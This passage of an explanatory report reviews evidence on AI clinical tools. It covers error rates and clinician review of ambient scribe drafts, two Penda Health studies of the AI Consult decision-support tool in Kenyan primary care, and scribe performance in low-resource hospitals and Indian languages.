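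The average also combines 18 experimental set-ups. One that first broke the transcript into separate facts produced 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best produced a single major hallucination. All the study's authors worked for Tortus AI, the company behind the scribe in the London evaluation, and they used a 2023 version of GPT-4. The results are better evidence of how much a model's instructions matter than of a current product's error rate.

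Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give a more recent estimate in *One note in three*. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. An AI model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then rejected any that they could reasonably dispute. At least one error remained in 31.3% of notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. One replaced ibuprofen in a medication list with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

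The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The 31.3% is close to the 32% at UC Davis, as are the rates of notes with omissions, at 15.4% and 18%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues had the same model review the same candidate errors in 115 of the notes under two instructions. It found errors in 27.8% of the notes when told to reject any candidate that was disputable, and in 96.5% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

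Human reviewers have the same problem. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair. The UC Davis pilot defined an omission as something the physician would have written but the draft left out, which is especially subjective. A physician who likes brief notes will find fewer omissions than one who likes long ones. An independent reviewer with a recording can catch things the physician forgot, but may also flag details the physician left out on purpose.

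All of these figures are for draft notes. To know how many errors are in its records, a hospital needs error rates for signed notes, and none of these studies provides them. Fox and colleagues call testing which errors clinicians catch when they sign "the obvious next step".

### Are human-written notes any better?

Doctors' notes contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

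Other comparisons have had mixed results. Fox and colleagues report that in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, which they describe as a vendor's study, reviewers evaluated the Suki scribe on 97 visits and found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. The 20% rate for physicians suggests that the reviewers defined hallucination broadly. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial that scored 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes received 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5, compared with 4.83).

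The largest gap in favour of humans comes from a Veterans Health Administration study. UW Medicine (2026) reports that Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Blinded raters preferred the human notes in all five cases. The AI scribes did worst on a visit about back pain with background noise, where their notes averaged 20.3 out of 50 and the human notes 43.8, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had accented speech, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

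This comparison makes the scribes look worse than they would in ordinary practice, because the clinicians wrote from a recording without having to look after the patient at the same time, and nobody had corrected the AI drafts. But it shows how much work a bad recording can leave for the clinician. The fairest test would compare signed AI-assisted notes with notes that doctors wrote during an ordinary clinic.

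### The case that review protects patients

The clinician who checks a scribe's draft has a big advantage over an outside reviewer because they were in the room, and the edits at UC Irvine show that clinicians use what they know from the visit. O'Kane and colleagues cite older research on speech recognition in which human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But an LLM's errors may be harder to spot, because they usually read well, while a speech recognition error often makes nonsense of the sentence.

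*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 LLM drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. The physicians' manual notes omitted the same items as the AI in 21 of 36 cases, so some of these omissions may not have mattered much. One invented procedure is far too little evidence to estimate how often physicians catch such errors.

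A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't notice an interpreter's mistakes in a draft note, however carefully they review it. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports simulations in which two scribes copied 55% and 60% of an interpreter's mistakes into the note. For mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, they copied 80% and 100%.

### The case that vigilance fades

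Checking drafts takes effort, and people tend to check less when it rarely seems useful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation complacency is the related habit of checking less because the system is usually right. Both reduce the work of checking but let errors through.

This makes the time savings reported in the trials harder to interpret. A physician who stops reading drafts carefully will spend less time in the note, and the EHR log will record the same saving as if the scribe had worked well. Lower workload scores could also reflect less careful reading. But thorough checking can use up the whole saving. In a study of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing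 the reply themselves.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes how clinicians at UC Irvine deal with this burden. Those whose notes need complex reasoning, or face close scrutiny from insurers and lawyers, often edit heavily or use the scribe only for the sections they trust. Using it selectively seems sensible, since a clinician who writes the assessment from scratch has no AI draft of it to check.

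The best direct evidence of poor checking also comes from those patient messages. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages with AI-drafted replies and planted errors in four of the drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

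In the simulation, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to fix each error properly. If the UC Davis physicians had missed serious errors that often, 260 to 300 would have reached the record, instead of the 60 estimated from unedited notes. That range is probably too high, because the physicians in the simulation had never met the patients, so they had no memory of a visit to compare with the draft, and they knew that no real patient would receive the reply.

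Evidence from radiology is more dramatic but further removed from note-writing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The review calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias, but reports finding no direct test of this. Gong and colleagues also treat automation bias and complacency as hypotheses.

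A second AI model could help with the checking, but it often misses omissions, the most common type of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the August 2026 audit, AI checkers were good at detecting added or altered content but detected omissions at close to chance. Human readers also had trouble with omissions. The most sensitive AI method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones.

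Better drafts would reduce the number of errors, but not necessarily the number that reach the record:

serious errors in signed notes = serious errors in drafts × share that clinicians miss

If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss 20% of these errors, about 1.1% of signed notes would have one. If a better model halved the rate in drafts but clinicians checked less carefully and missed 50%, the figure would rise to 1.3%. These miss rates are invented, because nobody has measured how vigilance changes as scribes improve. Missed errors can also affect more than one patient if developers train models on the signed notes.

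UC Davis plans to track how many notes physicians leave unedited, as an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. This takes little extra work because the vendor already collects the data, but the number could rise either because the drafts have improved or because physicians have stopped reading them. Telling these apart would require comparing a sample of the unedited notes with the recordings before the vendor deletes them.

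## Decision support in Kenyan primary care: two studies of AI Consult

Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to look for clinicians' mistakes. The tool reads what the clinician has typed into the EHR and comments on it. This makes it decision support rather than a scribe, since it doesn't listen to the consultation or draft a note.

Penda runs 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County, which are open day and night and receive about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, so clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a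 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

Penda is better equipped than most Kenyan clinics. It has had an EHR since 2017, and in 2019 it began adding decision trees that reminded clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). But the decision trees covered only a few conditions, so Penda turned to an LLM to cover the rest.

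### The version that clinicians had to ask

AI Consult began in February 2024 as a button in the EHR. Clinicians who wanted a second opinion clicked it, chose the kind of advice they wanted and got comments from an OpenAI model. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, with use rising from 4% to 47% of visits.

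Interviews with staff suggest why. Many clinicians saved the tool for difficult cases and skipped it when they felt confident, so they missed its help when they were confident but wrong. Slow internet delayed the answers, and clinicians found the full answers too long, so 61% of requests were for a short version. Some of the advice didn't suit Kenya. The tool recommended drugs that were unavailable there and mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

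In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from mid-2024 in which a clinician had requested the longest form of advice. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the record. Yet when clinicians rated the tool's answers with a thumbs up or down, 99.5% of the ratings were positive. Clicking a thumbs up takes much less effort than changing a treatment plan, so the ratings are weak evidence that the tool affected care.

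The reviewers judged that 115 of the answers (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, and that 67 of these (58%) carried over at least partly into the final record. Clinicians followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. They may have followed harmful advice more often because it was easier to follow, rather than more persuasive. When the researchers re-examined the answers flagged as major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Clinicians could follow such advice by doing nothing, while beneficial advice usually required them to change the plan. The researchers found no patient who had come to harm as a result of the harmful advice.

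Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 answers and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, reviewers checking 100 would find none only about once in 3,000 audits, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two sets of reviewers probably had different standards or looked at different kinds of answers.

### Graded alerts and alert fatigue

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record and moves on, the EHR sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five parts are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

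- Green is a tick, meaning that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Clinicians can keep their plan even after a red alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient diagnosed with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis did not mention anaemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia.

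Penda took several attempts to settle when AI Consult should check the record. At first, it planned to check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the treatment plan to the patient and didn't want to take it back. Checking earlier avoids this but produces many more responses. Clinicians in the 2025 study received 155,450 responses over 20,589 visits, about seven or eight per visit. If all of them had been pop-ups, clinicians would soon have dismissed them unread.

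Alert fatigue of this kind was already a problem in Penda's early testing. The model gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that busy clinicians could not realistically fill, and for missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. For a time, acknowledging a red alert also triggered another check of the unfinished note, which could produce a new red alert.

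Penda reduced false alarms mainly by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of what should count as red. A missing temperature or pulse still triggered a red alert, but an incomplete history was less likely to. Any threshold involves a trade-off, since a more lenient one interrupts clinicians less but misses more errors.

Better alerts alone weren't enough to get clinicians to resolve the problems flagged. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians with the tool and among those without it, for whom the model ran silently and only logged its responses. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved red alerts and their rankings. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

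### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the record

Penda and OpenAI studied this rollout at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose 57 clinicians, about half of those at each clinic, to get the tool, and 49 others worked without it. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Two digits seem to have been swapped, which makes no difference to the results.

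OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. On a five-point scale, a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues also had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records:

| Type of error | Reduction, physicians' ratings (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided, physicians' ratings | Reduction, GPT-4.1's ratings |
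|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 | 46.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 | 21.5% |

These figures come from the seven weeks after coaching began. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the improvement. Coaching probably helped, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and clinicians were also getting used to a tool that Penda was still fixing.

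The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, with agreement only "fair" by the usual statistical standard. But they didn't know which group a record came from, so random disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

The reductions are relative, and the published figures imply how common errors were to begin with:

fall in treatment errors = 1 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 7.2 percentage points

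rate without the tool = 7.2 ÷ 0.127 ≈ 57% of visits

The raters therefore found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool and in about 49% of visits with it. By the same calculation, they found a diagnosis error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. Even when the model's last response on treatment was a green tick, physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits.

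Clinicians may also have needed more time to get the tool's benefit. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Across 400,000 visits a year, an extra 3.4 minutes each would add up to nearly 23,000 hours, which would probably cost Penda far more than the software.

### Judging care by notes that the tool improves

The raters saw only the patients' records. AI Consult reads the same records and prompts clinicians to fill gaps in them, so it can improve the ratings in two ways. It may lead a clinician to ask about a symptom, order a test or drop an unnecessary drug, or it may lead them to record something they had already done.

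Suppose that 100 visits include 50 with poor care and another 10 with good care but notes too brief to show it. A rater would find errors in 60. If the tool only got clinicians to complete those 10 notes, the rater would find errors in 50, a 17% reduction, although no patient had received different care.

Some of the study's results fit this explanation. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where the record depends most on how much the clinician types. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The reductions in history and treatment errors were also larger when GPT-4.1 rated the notes than when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, since an LLM was rating notes that clinicians had revised to meet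 another LLM's criteria. Penda's rate of unresolved red alerts has the same weakness, because a clinician can sometimes clear an alert by adding a sentence to the note without treating the patient differently.

But better notes probably don't explain the whole difference between the groups. Physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines in the group with the tool, and a prescription records what the clinician did. In that group, the share of visits in which the clinician's first attempt triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned something, though part of it may have been how to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

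Asking patients avoids this problem. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (P = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients may have been satisfied because they got the antibiotic they wanted, whether or not they needed it.

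Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the group with the tool. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. One patient in each group died, and in both cases the model produced red alerts that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician had been assigned to work without the tool, so the alerts were logged but never shown. The other was a baby with low oxygen levels, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

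OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are co-authors. The results still attracted wide attention. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026) writes that they seemed like a turning point, but warns against "premature celebration".

### The randomised trial: did patients do better?

The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026), measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had helped Penda develop the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

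The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

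Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, where a figure below 1 favours the tool, but the result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = 0.13).

The adjusted result is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The group with the tool had eight more failures than the other group, but its odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment. Michigan Public describes this as a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that wasn't statistically significant, which could give the impression that the group with the tool had fewer failures.

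### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients, and didn't balance the groups within each clinic. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw an officer without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have treatment failures for reasons unrelated to the tool, this imbalance can distort the overall comparison.

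In an invented example, Clinic A treats sicker patients, most of whom see an officer with the tool. Clinic B treats healthier patients, most of whom see an officer without it.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, treatment failures | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, treatment failures | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 51 of 2,000 (2.55%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

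In each clinic, a quarter fewer patients have a treatment failure with the tool. But when the clinics are combined, the tool seems to increase failures by more than half, because most patients treated with it came from the clinic with sicker people. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.75 in both.

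The trial's adjustment is similar, but its statistical model also allows each clinical officer to have a different underlying failure rate. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on that model being about right and is based on fewer than 200 treatment failures.

The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. They came from a model that pulls each clinic's result towards the average across all 16, which is sensible when each clinic has only a few failures. Because this makes the estimates depend on each other, the 14 clinics don't count as 14 separate confirmations.

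### Better notes and plans, but no clear change in specific treatments

The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. Clinical officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times the odds for the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27). These results support the finding of the 2025 study, and they come from different reviewers and an analysis that did not involve OpenAI. But these ratings were also based on notes that the tool had helped to improve.

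The researchers also looked at several conditions where they could check particular decisions:

| | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on antibiotics, patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
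| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23 of 132 (17%) | 36 of 153 (24%) | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

All three estimates were slightly worse with the tool, but the intervals were wide, especially for antibiotics and blood pressure treatment, so it could have helped or harmed these patients. There was also no clear difference for malaria drugs or malnourished children. If the tool substantially improved treatment across all these areas of care, some sign of it should probably have appeared in these results.

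Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, compared with 54%), which was the only statistically significant difference. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons and did not correct for this.

The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. A more detailed comparison suggests that consultations with the tool were longer by no more than about a minute, much less than the 3.4-minute difference in the 2025 study. The studies may have measured time differently, but coaching could also be part of the reason. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, and clinicians who feel less pressure to resolve an alert probably spend less time on it.

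Running the model cost $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), which would more than cover that cost. The researchers decided on this comparison after the trial, so the result needs confirming. The $0.04 also excludes the cost of the engineers, the EHR that supplies the model with notes, and the training that makes clinicians more likely to act on its advice.

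### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. That last group of 4.2%, about one alert in 24, is a low rate for advice that a clinician checks, but it would be a serious problem if clinicians followed every alert without checking it.

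They didn't. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel then judged whether the officer's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified, and in 71.6% of cases it said no. This doesn't mean that 71.6% of patients received unjustified treatment, or that officers rejected 71.6% of the alerts. The paper's flow diagram breaks the 716 unjustified decisions down:

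| Response to the red alert | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

In nearly all of the unjustified decisions, the officer did less than the alert advised. This is the opposite of automation bias. Following a red alert takes extra work, whereas a physician can accept an AI-drafted reply to a patient by sending it.

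The panel may have been too harsh on the officers. It worked from the record, which wouldn't always show that a drug was out of stock or that a patient couldn't pay for a test. Clinicians in the 2025 study also complained of poor alerts. One said the tool flagged injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. In Michigan Public's report, Njeri says she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

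### No benefit, or one too small to detect?

The trial's main result can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, nobody has shown that AI Consult helps patients. The trial tested whether the tool reduced treatment failure and found no significant reduction. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, and the treatment decisions the researchers checked didn't improve. A clinic that buys the tool expecting healthier patients is going beyond the evidence.

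On the more hopeful reading, the tool has a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. The researchers had planned for 9,000 patients, which would have given them a good chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures would be a large effect for a tool that only gives advice, particularly at clinics that already followed guidelines well. Most of the confidence interval lies on the side of benefit, and it includes reductions of a third or more.

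Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That number may apply to a rarer outcome than treatment failure. In the paper, the researchers say that more than 100,000 patients would be needed to study rare events, and they had commissioned the calculation when considering whether to add serious events such as hospitalisation and death as a main outcome. For treatment failure, the standard formula gives a smaller number. If *p* is the failure rate without the tool and *q* the rate with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires:

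patients per group = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

With *p* at 2.0% and *q* at 1.55%, roughly what an odds ratio of 0.77 implies, this gives about 13,500 patients per group, or 27,000 in total. The trial's own allowances for grouping patients by clinical officer and for losing 10% of them raise the total to about 45,000. That is nearly five times the size of the actual trial, and enrolment at the same pace would take just over a year.

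The trial could have hidden a benefit because officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned. It also began four days after the 2025 study ended, with a similar number of clinicians, so any officers in the control group who had used AI Consult earlier in the year may have kept some habits they learned from it. On the other hand, the researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and only 29 in the other group. With only about 100 failures per group, even a few unrecorded failures would matter.

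The adjusted estimate and the better-rated treatment plans make a modest benefit seem somewhat more likely than none, but the trial is weak evidence for one. It is much stronger evidence against a large short-term benefit, such as halving treatment failures.

Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the 2025 records, but only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, which helps explain the contrast between the two studies. Most of what the physicians called errors can't have led to a recorded failure within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, including many that get better without treatment. For example, a patient with a cold recovers even if a clinician prescribes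 an unnecessary antibiotic.

Other errors take longer than two weeks to cause harm. Njeri describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. She listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. Missing the defect might have seriously harmed him later without changing his 14-day outcome. One case can't show how often this happens, and a study that followed patients for a year or more would be a better test than repeating the same trial with more people.

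The evidence on safety is similarly limited. Seventeen patients without the tool and 14 with it died or were hospitalised, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. The abstract calls AI Consult "safe", but the discussion adds that the trial couldn't rule out rare harms. The confidence interval for death or hospitalisation ranges from a 70% fall in the odds to almost a doubling.

It is also unclear how well the tool would work elsewhere. A rural public clinic with no quality programme might have more errors for it to catch. But AI Consult needs a reliable internet connection and a clinician who types detailed notes during the visit. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, and Penda had to coach them to change. Where clinicians have less time to type, an ambient scribe might supply the notes, if it works in the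 local languages and conditions.

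## Ambient scribes in hospitals and clinics with few resources

Doctors at Groote Schuur Hospital, a public teaching hospital in Cape Town, still wrote notes by hand when researchers tested an ambient scribe there. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compares the scribe's drafts with the doctors' finished notes across 49 encounters. The scribe worked from the raw recording without separating the speakers, and nobody corrected the transcripts or drafts.

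Assessors scored each note from 0 to 5 on what the patient reported, what the clinician found, the assessment and the plan. The AI notes averaged 4.9 overall and the handwritten notes 2.9. The AI note was better in 48 of the 49 encounters and tied in the other. The paper reports a 97.1% probability of better documentation (95% credible interval 91.0% to 99.8%). This seems to be an estimate of how often the AI note would be better in similar encounters, not the probability that AI notes are better on average.

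The assessors also graded errors from 1 (least serious) to 5. A distortion is something the doctor or patient said that the note recorded wrongly.

| Error type | AI notes, all errors | AI notes, grades 3 to 5 | Handwritten notes, all errors | Handwritten notes, grades 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 15 | 11 | 131 | 93 |
| Hallucination | 21 | 1 | 23 | 19 |
| Distortion | 5 | 4 | 15 | 11 |

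Errors had a major clinical impact in one AI note (2%) and 19 handwritten ones (39%). The worst AI error came from unclear audio, which led the scribe to record that a patient was pregnant and add a plan to match. Most of its hallucinations were milder, such as recording advice nobody had given to return urgently if symptoms got worse. One handwritten note named the wrong level of the spine for an operation the patient had consented to.

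According to the abstract, moderate-to-severe errors of every type were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. For distortions, that depends on whether "moderate" includes grade 3. If it does, the counts are 11 and 4, which is less than three times as many.

A bigger problem is that the assessors judged both notes against the recording. A doctor can see that a patient walks normally and write "normal gait" without saying it aloud, but the assessors counted findings like this as hallucinations if the recording didn't support them. Some of the 19 serious hallucinations in the handwritten notes may therefore have been correct observations. The assessors also didn't penalize the scribe for leaving out things that only the doctor could see.

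This can't explain most of the gap, because omissions made up more than three quarters of the handwritten notes' errors. Thirty-five were grade 4, including missing records of consent discussions and of neurological problems found on examination. The scribe's notes were clearly more complete, at least at this one hospital. Many of the published examples come from neurosurgery, where doctors have a lot to explain aloud, so the advantage may be smaller in a clinic with short visits.

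### Why the result differs from American studies

In the Veterans Health Administration study, where human notes were better than the AI scribes' notes, the clinicians wrote from recordings. At Groote Schuur, doctors wrote by hand while seeing patients. An AI draft of the same quality could look poor next to a note written from a recording but excellent next to one handwritten during a visit.

A scribe is also likely to save less time where doctors write short notes by hand. American doctors type long notes, partly to satisfy insurers, so a scribe can save them typing. A doctor who writes five lines by hand could easily spend longer checking a full-page draft than writing those lines. GPs in the English Midlands, who already typed brief notes quickly, had the same problem. At a hospital like Groote Schuur, the stronger argument for a scribe is a better record for the next doctor. The evaluation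 couldn't measure time savings because the doctors still wrote their own notes.

### Paper files, weak connections and noisy rooms

A hospital without an EHR has nowhere to put a digital draft, so staff would have to print it for the paper file or keep a second set of records. Mumbai's public hospitals plan to add speech-to-text as the next phase of an existing digital records system, according to Srivastava (2026) in *Mumbai Healthcare Update*. In Newzroom dot Africa's *Wits student says startup can transcribe doctor consultations in South African languages* (2026), the Johannesburg start-up HISA Health says it can transcribe consultations in South Africa's official languages and turn scanned paper records into editable files. The company says it is also looking for local servers to keep patients' data in the country.

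Most scribes also send audio or text to a remote server. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes shared devices and intermittent connections in outpatient departments, but doesn't measure how often a dropped connection delays or loses a note. In Nairobi, slow internet delayed advice from AI Consult even though that tool sent only text.

Vendors acknowledge that noise is a problem. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India. The representative of one, which reported about 2,500 sites, said that "half the time the quality of the sound itself was bad" or there was too much noise. Relatives often speak for the patient, and nurses and receptionists interrupt. In a set of simulated Indian consultations, 12% of speaking turns contained an interruption, compared with almost none in two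 widely used sets of simulated Western consultations. A scribe that does well on the Western recordings may therefore do much worse in an Indian clinic.

Hospitals can't easily check this before buying. The Jaiswal survey found only one set of real Indian clinical conversations, and it is not public. Results from the four organisations can't show which product is best, because each organisation tests its product on its own data and they track different things, including clinicians' edits, recognition of important words, speed and cost.

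### Accents, languages and missing words

The one real Indian set comes from a psychiatric and neurological hospital in Bangalore. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, ran eight speech recognition models on 162 interviews there, recorded on Android phones without special arrangements for sound. Four of the models had these word error rates:

| Model | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
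|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Google speech-to-text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |

Newer models may do better, but the differences are large enough to determine whether a scribe is usable. In Kannada, a language of southern India, most of Whisper's errors were missing words. An LLM can sometimes work out a misspelt drug name from the context, but it can't restore a sentence missing from the transcript.

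Sarvam, an Indian model, made more errors with patients' speech than with doctors' in all three languages, which matters because most of the medical history comes from the patient. It also made more errors with patients who had not completed a degree (43.2%) than with graduates (37.6%), but much of that gap reflects language, since graduates were more likely to be interviewed in English, where the model made fewer errors. Within English, it did slightly worse with graduates, and within Hindi the gap was only about two percentage points.

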